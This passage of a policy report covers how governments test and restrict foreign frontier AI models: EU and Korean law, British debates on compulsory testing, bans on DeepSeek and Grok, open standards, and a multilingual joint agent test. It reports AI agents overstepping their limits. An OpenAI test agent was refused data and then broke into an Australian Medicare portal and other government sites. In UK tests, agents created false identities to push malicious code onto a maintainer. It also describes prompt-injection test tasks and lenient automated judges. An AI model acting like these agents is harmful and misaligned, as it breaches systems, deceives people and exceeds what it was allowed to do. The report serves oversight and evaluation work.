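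The Act did little to help the EU get access to Claude Mythos. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the staff to enforce its rules on such models, and Virkkunen replied with the staff numbers above. Anthropic itself offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has no power to enforce the Act's rules on models. After long negotiations, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only around 10 September.

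UK AISI had no legal power, but it had access to both models months before the EU did. It had an existing relationship with Anthropic, and the company valued its testers' work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because its powers began only in August and the American export directive of June cut off all foreigners for part of the period. Still, the Commission had its powers for over a month before ENISA's tests began, and nothing public suggests that it used Article 92 to speed them up.

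Neither approach worked for Mythos 5.1. A developer that faces both an EU request for access and an American ban on sharing can keep the model out of Europe, so that the request no longer applies. Market-access law is therefore weaker for restricted models, which may worry a government most, than for models that developers want to sell widely.

### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea's Framework Act on artificial intelligence was enacted in January 2025 and took effect a year later. Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This is broader than the EU's wording because it covers effects as well as supply. The Commission official's theory about escaped models would be easier to defend under the Korean text than under the EU's.

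The safety duties in Article 32 apply to AI systems trained with more computing power than a limit set by decree, which is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The decree also takes account of how advanced and how risky the system is. The company has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

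Article 36 requires large foreign companies without a Korean address to appoint a domestic representative. The decree sets the threshold at worldwide revenue of one trillion won, Korean revenue from AI services of ten billion won, or an average of one million daily users in Korea. A foreign developer with few Korean customers may therefore have safety duties under Article 32 without having to appoint a local representative.

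Article 30, which concerns the testing and certification of AI for safety and reliability, is weaker than some comparisons suggest. A company that provides high-impact AI, such as a system used in medical care or hiring, need only "endeavour" to have it certified beforehand, and the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. The article also does not cover general-purpose models as such.

Korea requires developers to assess risks under Article 32 but does not require them to put a model through a defined test. Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 as one of only two binding evaluation duties on developers in their twenty jurisdictions, which is wrong on the wording of the statute. Their abstract is more accurate, as it recognises no such duty outside the EU.

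| | EU AI Act | Korea's Framework Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with further conditions |
| Main safety duties | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to incidents, report to the ministry |
| Local representative | Any developer from outside the EU, with an exception for some open-source models | Foreign companies above a set size |
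| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won |

For a developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum European fine is €600 million, or about eleven days of revenue. At 1,700 won to the euro, the maximum Korean fine is about €17,600, which the developer earns in 28 seconds. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the EU limit is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so a small developer can face a proportionally larger fine. For a developer with €100 million in turnover, 3% would be only €3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply.

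When a company neglects its safety duties, the Korean ministry first investigates and orders it to stop or correct the violation. It can fine the company only for disobeying that order. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. For a large foreign developer, the order matters far more than the fine, because defying it would damage relations with a government that is also a customer and a regulator of its other business.

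### Whether such laws change how developers build models

Some supporters of the AI Act hope it will influence developers well beyond Europe through the "Brussels effect", in which a company follows EU rules everywhere because running two versions of its business costs more. If this works for AI, Europeans would benefit from safer models even when the dangerous use occurs in another country.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht does not expect countries to succeed in binding foreign AI developers through the laws of their own markets. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that a rule that becomes too annoying for a frontier developer will not last, because the developer can "quickly enlist the US administration" and use its own economic weight. He thinks such laws work best when officials settle them quietly, and that AI is now too prominent for that. He also says that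 open attempts to steer American companies from abroad make American voters and politicians more hostile to AI safety.

There is evidence of the pressure he describes. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports growing criticism of EU digital rules from the Trump administration. The EU has also postponed parts of the AI Act. Uuk reports that the impact assessments required of some users of high-risk systems, for example, will now apply from December 2027. But the powers over general-purpose models began on the planned date, and while the criticism was growing, the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, so it is evidently willing to penalise an American company in at least some cases.

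The information requests do not settle whether Leicht's prediction is right, because it concerns rules that become burdensome, and a large company can answer a letter with little effort. A demand to evaluate an unprotected version of a model, or to delay a profitable release, would be a better test. The political climate may also change after the American midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped the result would help its push for a global agreement on AI. Leicht had already argued that even a Democratic administration would not welcome European regulation of American AI companies.

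Another objection, which Schwab and colleagues summarise from a 2026 paper by Christoph, is that developers can comply in Europe without changing anything elsewhere. EU data-protection law forced companies to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and it then made little sense to keep a weaker version for other markets. An AI developer can go through the expensive training once, sell the same model everywhere, and write the extra risk assessments only for Europe. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where a duty to reduce risk might require changes to the model itself.

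In a 2025 paper that Schwab and colleagues also discuss, Iradukunda argues instead that the EU's code of practice becomes the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model and customising a model for each market is expensive. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

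Both arguments are right about different measures. Whether a developer can limit a measure to Europe depends on where the measure sits.

| Measure | Can the developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Documents and incident reports | Yes. It can send them only to the AI Office. |
| Filters and monitoring | Yes. They run alongside the model, and the developer can set them by account or country. |
| Refusal training | Only by training and maintaining a separate version of the model. |
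| Protection of the weights against theft | Hardly. A thief who steals the weights in California has the same model. |
| Evaluation before release | Partly. The developer learns the results for every market but can still release the model elsewhere first. |

So far, the Act's visible effects have been in the first row, with the Office asking for information and the companies supplying it. There is no public case of a developer retraining a model because the Act required it, although a developer could easily do so without announcing it. The August questions about theft are more promising, since a developer that improved its security in response would protect everyone. Leicht calls the code's safety chapter a "very effective" way to implement the Act, but doubts that the gain over California's transparency law was worth the effort.

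OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, but agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. These incidents are evidence that the EU's rules do not already guarantee careful practice worldwide. They are weaker evidence about what the rules could achieve with stronger enforcement, since the Commission had no power to enforce them when the July attacks took place.

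A developer that finds Europe's conditions too demanding can also withhold the model from Europe or launch it there later, a possibility that neither Christoph nor Iradukunda emphasises. In 2026, Anthropic's caution and American policy kept Mythos from most foreign users, and there is no evidence that the AI Act was the reason. The episode still showed that a developer can run a frontier model for some time with almost no foreign customers. A country with a much smaller market than the EU's should assume that developers will find it easier to leave that market than to change a model.

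### The British debate on compulsory testing

The British government has kept testing voluntary, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of its approach (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). He noted that UK AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. If developers hand over their models voluntarily, a statute might bring legal disputes and delay without giving the institute much more access.

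Events soon weakened this defence. Later that month, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions during UK AISI's cyber tests. In the worst case, an agent created false identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Three days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether the government was considering statutory requirements. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked what duties developers had to report such incidents.

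Critics of the voluntary system, such as the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, want testing to be compulsory. They can point out that some developers broke their promises after the Bletchley Park summit, and that secrecy hides how often this happens. A statute would also let the institute publish an unwelcome finding without fearing that it would lose access to the developer's next model.

But a law that applied to models on sale in the UK would not have covered Mythos 5.1, the model that prompted Newton-Rex's call. If the White House asks a developer to wait for American tests, a British law could not cancel that request. It could only make the developer delay its British launch until UK AISI had finished testing.

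That would still be useful for a model on general sale. A law could forbid a developer to offer a frontier model in the UK until, say, 20 working days after the institute received it. The developer would then have a reason to deliver early and to ask Washington for a quick review. British users might get new models later than Americans, and companies would complain that they were losing ground to competitors. Some developers might also give the institute only what the statute required and stop the informal help they now provide, such as disabling safeguards or explaining a strange result.

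A law would have to specify what developers must submit. eWEEK notes that testing the base model is different from testing an agent with tools, network access and permission to run commands. The July incidents involved such agents. If a statute required only a chat interface with the safeguards on, the institute would have guaranteed access but could not use it to measure the danger.

Compulsory government testing before release would go further than the EU's law, which leaves evaluation to the developer and allows the AI Office to step in. The UK has a smaller market than the EU but better-established testers. A modest first step would be to require developers that sell frontier models in the UK to tell the institute about each major release in advance, give a reason if they withhold it from testing, and report serious incidents. Developers would not have to hand over a model, so this requirement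 would be less likely to conflict with an American restriction. It would also give Parliament the facts it lacked in September, including whether a developer had refused access by its own choice or because another government told it to.

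## Restricting a foreign model already in use

Access agreements and laws on testing matter most before a model reaches the public. Once people in a country are using a foreign model, an institute without enforcement powers has to pass its findings to an authority that can act on them. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the authorities they mapped have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Even without a law about AI models, a data-protection authority can act on what a chatbot does with people's messages, and a bank supervisor can act on how a bank uses one.

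The institute has to describe its finding in terms that fit the other body's law. If it finds that a model obeys instructions hidden in emails, a bank supervisor would treat this as a weakness in a bank's controls, and a data-protection authority would treat it as a way for strangers to extract customers' details. A finding that a model can provide too much information about pathogens may fit no existing statute, in which case the institute can only warn ministers.

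### Borrowed powers

| Route | Who has to obey | Typical speed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement and device bans | Agencies and their suppliers | Days for a ban, months for new contract terms | Everyone outside government |
| Data protection | The company that handles the personal data | Days for an urgent order, months for a full investigation | Dangerous abilities that involve no personal data |
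| Online safety | Platforms and other services that the statute names | Months for a ruling, though a company may act sooner | Private use, and chatbots outside the statute |
| Financial supervision | Banks, insurers and other licensed firms | Usually months | Users outside finance |
| Cyber security law | Operators of essential services | Hours or days for incident reports | Attacks that the operator has not noticed |
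| App-store removal | The store, or a developer that withdraws its own app | Hours or days | Websites and apps already on people's phones |
| Network blocking | Internet providers | Hours or days | Users who route around the block, and local copies |

Procurement is often the quickest route because the government is restricting only itself. On 4 February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices and to prevent new installations. The department did not have to prove that the company had broken a law. The direction did not apply to private use. A ban on a named company can also fail to cover other products that contain its model, such as an American coding tool built on Chinese weights.

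Contract terms can be more precise than a ban. When a government sets test requirements for the AI it buys, as Japan does in its 2026 procurement guideline, an institute can turn a finding into a requirement, such as a limit on how often hidden instructions may hijack an agent. A supplier that fails the test loses the contract but can still sell to others, so the effect depends on how much the government buys.

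A financial supervisor can threaten a bank's licence, as in the United Arab Emirates, but it can only make the bank change or drop the model. Cyber security law also binds the user of the technology more often than its developer. The EU's network security rules, for example, require operators of essential services to send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident, so they don't have to report intrusions they never notice.

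### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 how the company handled personal data, and issued an order two days later. According to the order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that EU data-protection law did not apply to it.

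On 30 January the Garante found that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and people who had already registered could log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, so EU law did apply. It found several violations, including a privacy policy available only in English, storage of the data in China without the required safeguards, and the lack of a representative in the EU. It ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy immediately, with criminal penalties and fines if the company disobeyed.

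A chatbot can hardly run without its users' messages and account details, so the Garante's order against DeepSeek amounted to a ban on the service. But the order's force was uncertain because the company had no Italian office and no EU representative. The only visible change was the app's removal, which came before the order. The Garante set no end date. It opened an investigation the same day and called DeepSeek's reply entirely insufficient, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (Garante, 2025).

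New downloads of the DeepSeek app stopped in South Korea on the evening of 15 February 2025, after the country's Personal Information Protection Commission had found that DeepSeek was passing user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* describes the suspension as voluntary, at the commission's request, although it names ByteDance, apparently by mistake, as the company that agreed to it. The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports that people who already had the app or used the website could continue, though the commission advised them to keep personal information out of their prompts.

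The commission published its findings on 24 April. It told DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and to delete the prompts it had already transferred, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek had ten days to accept, after which the recommendation would have the status of an order, and 60 days to report what it had done, according to The Asia Business Daily. The commission planned at least two checks. DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations, published a privacy policy in Korean, and resumed downloads on 28 April, 72 days after they stopped, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

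One likely reason for the difference is that DeepSeek wanted Korean users, while it had told the Garante that it had no plans for Italy. Keeping a company out of a market is a threat only if the company wants to be in it. Both authorities dealt only with data because their powers went no further, and neither action affected the weights that people had downloaded.

### Grok's images

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised them further safeguards. Users could get around such a block with a VPN, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country, but a block still keeps out casual users and shows the developer that the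 government is serious.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, chose a slower process, opening a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Two days later, X announced that it would stop Grok on its platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X was under pressure from several governments at once, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to Ofcom. Ofcom also said it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app under the Act, which covers only some kinds of chatbot.

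X could change Grok for every user within days because Grok ran on servers its owner controlled. The images were public, so none of the three governments had to test the model to know that something was wrong. An institute could have contributed more afterwards, by checking whether the new safeguards worked and whether small changes to a request would defeat them.

### The Medicare portal

The most serious Australian case of 2026 involved a model that nobody in Australia was using. OpenAI was testing an internal agent without the safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data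 from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read non-public files and left a small test file behind. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, which were on a separate system from the portal's aggregate statistics.

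According to *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

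Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon an aide to the minister had asked Services Australia whether it had involved the institute, and the agency's head of information security said it had not. The aide suggested telling the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

Australia's AI Safety Institute could not have restricted the model, because it has no power over companies. Its stated goals are to test models, support regulators and agencies, and shape how AI develops in Australia's interests. There was also no product to withdraw, because the agent was an unreleased model running on OpenAI's own computers. Countries usually restrict a model through somebody who supplies or uses it there, but the only party in Australia was the victim.

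Australia's AI safety body could still have helped if someone had contacted it in the first week. It could have asked OpenAI for the full record of the run, judged whether the company's public models might do the same thing, and told other agencies what to look for in their logs. Services Australia treated the breach as an ordinary software flaw and rated its impact as low, which was reasonable for a portal of aggregate statistics. But the AI agent's response to being refused data was evidence about OpenAI's models, and the cyber security staff had no particular reason to study it.

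Other government bodies did more. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI on 16 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and announced a forensic investigation and a taskforce, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI had probably committed no offence under existing law, according to an ABC report relayed in Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026).

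A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said that staff had wanted more facts before telling anyone. In testimony reported in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said they had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

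The hearing gave the government information it had lacked. In September, ministers believed that the agent's visits to three other government websites were normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

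### What Australia has changed

On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies but did not publish the review. He also announced a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on developers. The AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If parliament agrees, the institute will remain advisory but will be able to send its findings to an enforcement body.

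None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 but has not said which companies the duties would cover or when they would begin, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The recommendations are also weaker than some coverage suggested. In the wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), officials are asked only to "consider options", one of which is a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, whereas HeadTopics reported that the recommendations included creating that offence. David Shoebridge of the Greens called the package a surrender to the technology industry because the government had only promised to consider its toughest measures, according to Qubit.

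The proposed duties would apply to frontier companies that operate in Australia and would cover security "across all stages of development and deployment". That wording could cover a test in San Francisco, which the EU's AI Act largely excludes. When a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the new rules, Albanese did not answer directly.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have known by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. The 54 days before OpenAI noticed would not have changed, because shortening that period depends on monitoring by the developer. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time, and that this had allowed it to report another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

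The review also recommended exploring legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses. Near misses matter because the same behaviour may do serious damage on another occasion. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison which found that neither California's law nor the EU's requires developers to report them. Protection would encourage honest reports, but if it is too broad, a company could escape a penalty for careless testing by reporting the result promptly.

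The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the new system's qualified evaluators and investigators would come from. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the Australian breach and promised procedures for containing incidents with AI agents and supporting the people they affect, according to The Tribune.

### From a finding to a restriction

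Suppose an institute finds that a foreign image model will undress people in ordinary photographs. If the model is closed, the finding could lead to a restriction in five steps:

1. The institute records the version, the prompts, the dates and the share of requests that succeed. If making the images would itself be illegal, it gets legal authority before it starts.
2. It checks that it may share the result. An agreement on pre-release access may forbid this, so the agreement should name the regulators who can receive findings. Otherwise the institute can repeat the test after launch with an ordinary account.
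3. The online safety regulator writes to the developer and sets a deadline. If the statute does not cover the service, the data-protection authority may be able to act instead, since a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data.
4. The developer changes its filters for every user. The institute then tests the model again, preferably from an account that the developer cannot link to it.
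5. If the developer refuses, the authority asks the app stores to remove the app or orders internet providers to block the service, where the law allows.

With an open-weight model, the first two steps are easier because the institute needs no agreement with the developer. The regulator can also take the third step against the developer's own website and against local companies that host the model, and it may persuade a download site to remove the files. But the fourth step fails for anyone who already has a copy. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and blocking the developer's website doesn't affect a model running on a home computer.

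From then on the state can act only against people, for example by prosecuting someone who makes or shares the images. Most existing prohibitions work this way. Schwab and colleagues found that the prohibitions they mapped address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. The institute can still help by publishing the hashes of the files so employers and hosting companies can find copies on their machines, but this stops working once someone alters the file.

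For a model that can attack networks, the equivalent last step is to fix the networks. Tony Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, said the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The Tribune reported that the British government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If Burke's figure is right, eight days is still far too long.

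### The costs of restriction

A restriction takes a service away from people who were using it properly. A hospital that has built its records system on a closed model may need months to move to another one, and staff lose the tool in the meantime if the order takes effect immediately. Cybersecurity teams also lose a tool for defending systems. In two British government pilots, frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities. The Korean commission limited the disruption by stopping only new downloads, but existing users stayed exposed to the problem it was investigating.

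Some users will also switch to a substitute, which may be worse. Someone who loses the DeepSeek app can use the website, another company's service or a downloaded copy. A downloaded copy solves the privacy problem but lacks the developer's filters. An institute that advises a regulator should therefore estimate where users will go and test the likely substitutes first. If the main substitute has the same flaw, a public warning may do as much good as a ban.

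Retaliation is harder to estimate. The breach drew attention to Australia's technology relations with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and the government wants more such investment. Anton Leicht warns that developers can enlist the US administration. His warning applies most strongly to a ban on an American company's main product, and much less to a duty to report incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

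A country with little bargaining power should usually start with reporting requirements and rules for its own purchases, and block a service only if the developer refuses to stop serious harm. When it restricts a service, it should say exactly what the developer must change to return. DeepSeek received such a list in South Korea and was available again within days.

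## Writing open standards that foreign developers will follow

A standard can influence a developer while it is still training and testing a model, whereas a regulator that restricts a model usually acts after people have begun to use it. An open standard is a published specification or test method that anyone may use, so a government can write one without authority over the companies it hopes will follow it. But those companies can ignore it, and they have little reason to follow it unless doing so saves them money or trouble.

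### Four things called standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes formal standards on AI jointly with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, after national standards bodies vote on the drafts. CEN and CENELEC do the same in Europe. Codes of practice are usually quicker to write and list commitments for companies to sign. Evaluators also use the word "standard" for shared test methods and software, and officials use it for published best practice, which companies don't sign.

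| Kind | Example | Who writes it | Who can read it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how a company manages its AI | Experts chosen by national standards bodies, many of them company employees | Usually anyone who pays for a copy | Companies and the auditors who certify them |
| Code of practice | The EU's code for general-purpose AI models | Independent experts, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners | Anyone | Developers that sign it, and the EU AI Office |
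| Shared test method or software | Inspect, from UK AISI | An institute, university or company | Anyone | Evaluators |
| Published best practice | Ten American practices for handling AI incidents | Government agencies or industry groups | Anyone | Developers that choose to |

An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 checks its procedures but does not test its models. Inspect can test a model, but it sets no rules for what the developer should do with the result.

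A government's voluntary code can also become the basis for a standards body's specification. DSIT, then the British science ministry, wrote a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI and said it would continue with "plans to create a global standard". In 2025 ETSI, a European standards body whose documents are free, published a specification based on the code. A government with no frontier developer can do the same, because it needs a good draft and patient officials rather than power over a company.

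### How a voluntary document gains force

The strongest way to get foreign developers to follow a standard is to create a legal presumption of compliance. Legislators write a general duty, such as managing a system's risks. A standards body works out the details, and the government checks and formally recognises the result. Officials then presume that a company following the standard has met the duty. A company may use another method, but it has to prove that its method is good enough, so most companies would rather follow the standard.

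A large buyer can get a similar effect through a contract. Suppose a hospital requires its software supplier to provide test results in a standard format. If the product runs on a foreign model, the supplier has to ask the model's developer for those results. One hospital will not change a frontier developer's behaviour, but a government that writes the same clause into all its contracts might. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company without these results, or charge it more.

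Developers may also adopt a common standard to avoid a different test in every country. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from a Washington think tank, warns that proving a product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often too expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have similarly objected that the British and American institutes test models differently, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Developers' wish to avoid duplicate tests gives institutes some bargaining power without any new law, provided that the institutes accept each other's results. If each institute adopts the common method but still runs the whole test itself, the developer saves very little.

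CSIS hopes that good test results will also become a selling point, as they have for cars. The American road safety agency rates new cars out of five stars, and manufacturers advertise the ratings. The comparison is too optimistic for now. Car buyers can understand a crash rating. The agency can also set compulsory rules and order recalls, while most AI institutes can do neither.

### The EU's harmonised standards and code of practice

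A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write in support of a particular law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with that law.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards by the end of April 2025 to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The two bodies missed the deadline, and the first draft went out for public comment only in October 2025. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules, largely because companies had no standards to follow.

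Those standards do not cover general-purpose models as such, for which the Act relies on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. CSIS notes that Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before developers' duties began on 2 August. The code was still far quicker to produce than the harmonised standards.

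The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A developer that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but does not get the full presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard provides. A developer that refuses must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Most of the large developers signed, but Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. How much refusing disadvantages Meta depends on whether the AI Office examines it more closely than the signatories.

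One definition in the code could give advice from institutes outside the EU some legal weight within it. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and a document published by METR (2025) quotes the definition of that phrase as the forefront of research and technology "that goes beyond best practice". The standard signatories must meet should therefore rise as best practice improves. If UK AISI publishes a better way to contain agents during tests and other developers adopt it, the AI Office can ask a signatory why it has not done the same, even though no British law requires anyone to follow UK AISI's advice.

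### Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect in April 2024 as free software for testing language models. An evaluator describes a test in three parts: the tasks, how the model will attempt them (including any tools it may use), and the scoring rule. Inspect then runs the test on the model the evaluator chooses. Another institute can run the same test on a different model, or change one part to see how much the change affects the score.

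In November 2024 AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, and in August 2025 it released tools for running agents inside sandboxes. It published an Engineering Playbook in June 2026 and later that year released optstop, a tool that saves computing time by repeating a test only while the result is still uncertain. AISI suggests that organisations starting from nothing use the playbook's five layers as a design for "building their own AISI". This could save a small institute months of engineering, though it still needs people who can judge whether a test is good.

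Inspect's users include other governments' evaluators. The EU AI Office, Australia and UK AISI ran tests in a joint exercise that used Inspect's formats. METR, the American evaluator that advises the AI Office, has switched to Inspect for measuring how long a task a model can complete.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should share evaluation software by default, because it helps others and reveals no company's secrets. But she warns about a "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and so makes the same mistakes. An institute that adopts Inspect should therefore write at least some of its own tests.

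### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with a declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and first met that November in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they changed its mandate and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name omits "safety" and describes the work more narrowly as measurement, which is probably easier for a sceptical American government to support.

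In July 2026 the members completed their first guidance on best practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents as part of a continuing effort. Much of the practical knowledge behind this guidance comes from joint tests, in which several institutes run the same evaluation and compare results. After a pilot in November 2024, Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, on testing in different languages, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. The third concerned agents, and the network first published its results in July 2025. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, stresses that this exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

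### One test in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the third exercise. Singapore led a set of tests on fraud and the leaking of sensitive information. The institutes translated 156 English tasks, and 132 simulated tools for the agents to use, into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, so even a small institute can contribute to a shared test.

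Some tasks openly asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In a third group, the agent could accidentally leak something, for example by posting a tweet that included a password. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged the agents' behaviour. People fluent in each language then made their own judgements, and the institutes used these human judgements to calculate the results.

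| Measure | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of Model A, a larger closed model | 33% | 57% |
| Pass rate of Model B, a smaller open-weight model | 14% | 35% |
| How often judge Model C disagreed with people | 15% | 36% |
| How often judge Model D disagreed with people | 23% | 41% |

Model A's average pass rate was about 46%. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near that level has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the 24-point gap between Model A's best and worst languages is too large to be chance alone, but many of the smaller gaps could be. English did somewhat better overall, at about 40%, but only because of Model A. No language was consistently the safest across both models and all kinds of task.

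Even the large gaps do not prove that a model is less safe in one language. Some translators changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed. For certain tasks, the scoring rules also counted an agent as failing if it could not complete an innocent request, and about 30% of innocent tasks in English failed in execution. The pass rate therefore combines unsafe behavior with technical mistakes. A standard should require separate figures for each, because a more capable version of the model might stop making technical mistakes and complete more of the harmful tasks.

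The results for the judges matter more for a standard, because institutes increasingly use models to score tests that are too long for people to read. The judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient. In one case, the judges classed a task as harmless even though it required the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the people. An institute in Nairobi that used an automatic judge checked only in English could pass a model that Kenyan reviewers would fail.

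Annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether a record showed harm, or whether the task was malicious at all. For example, it was unclear whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to judge such cases before testing begins.

### One test in several laboratories

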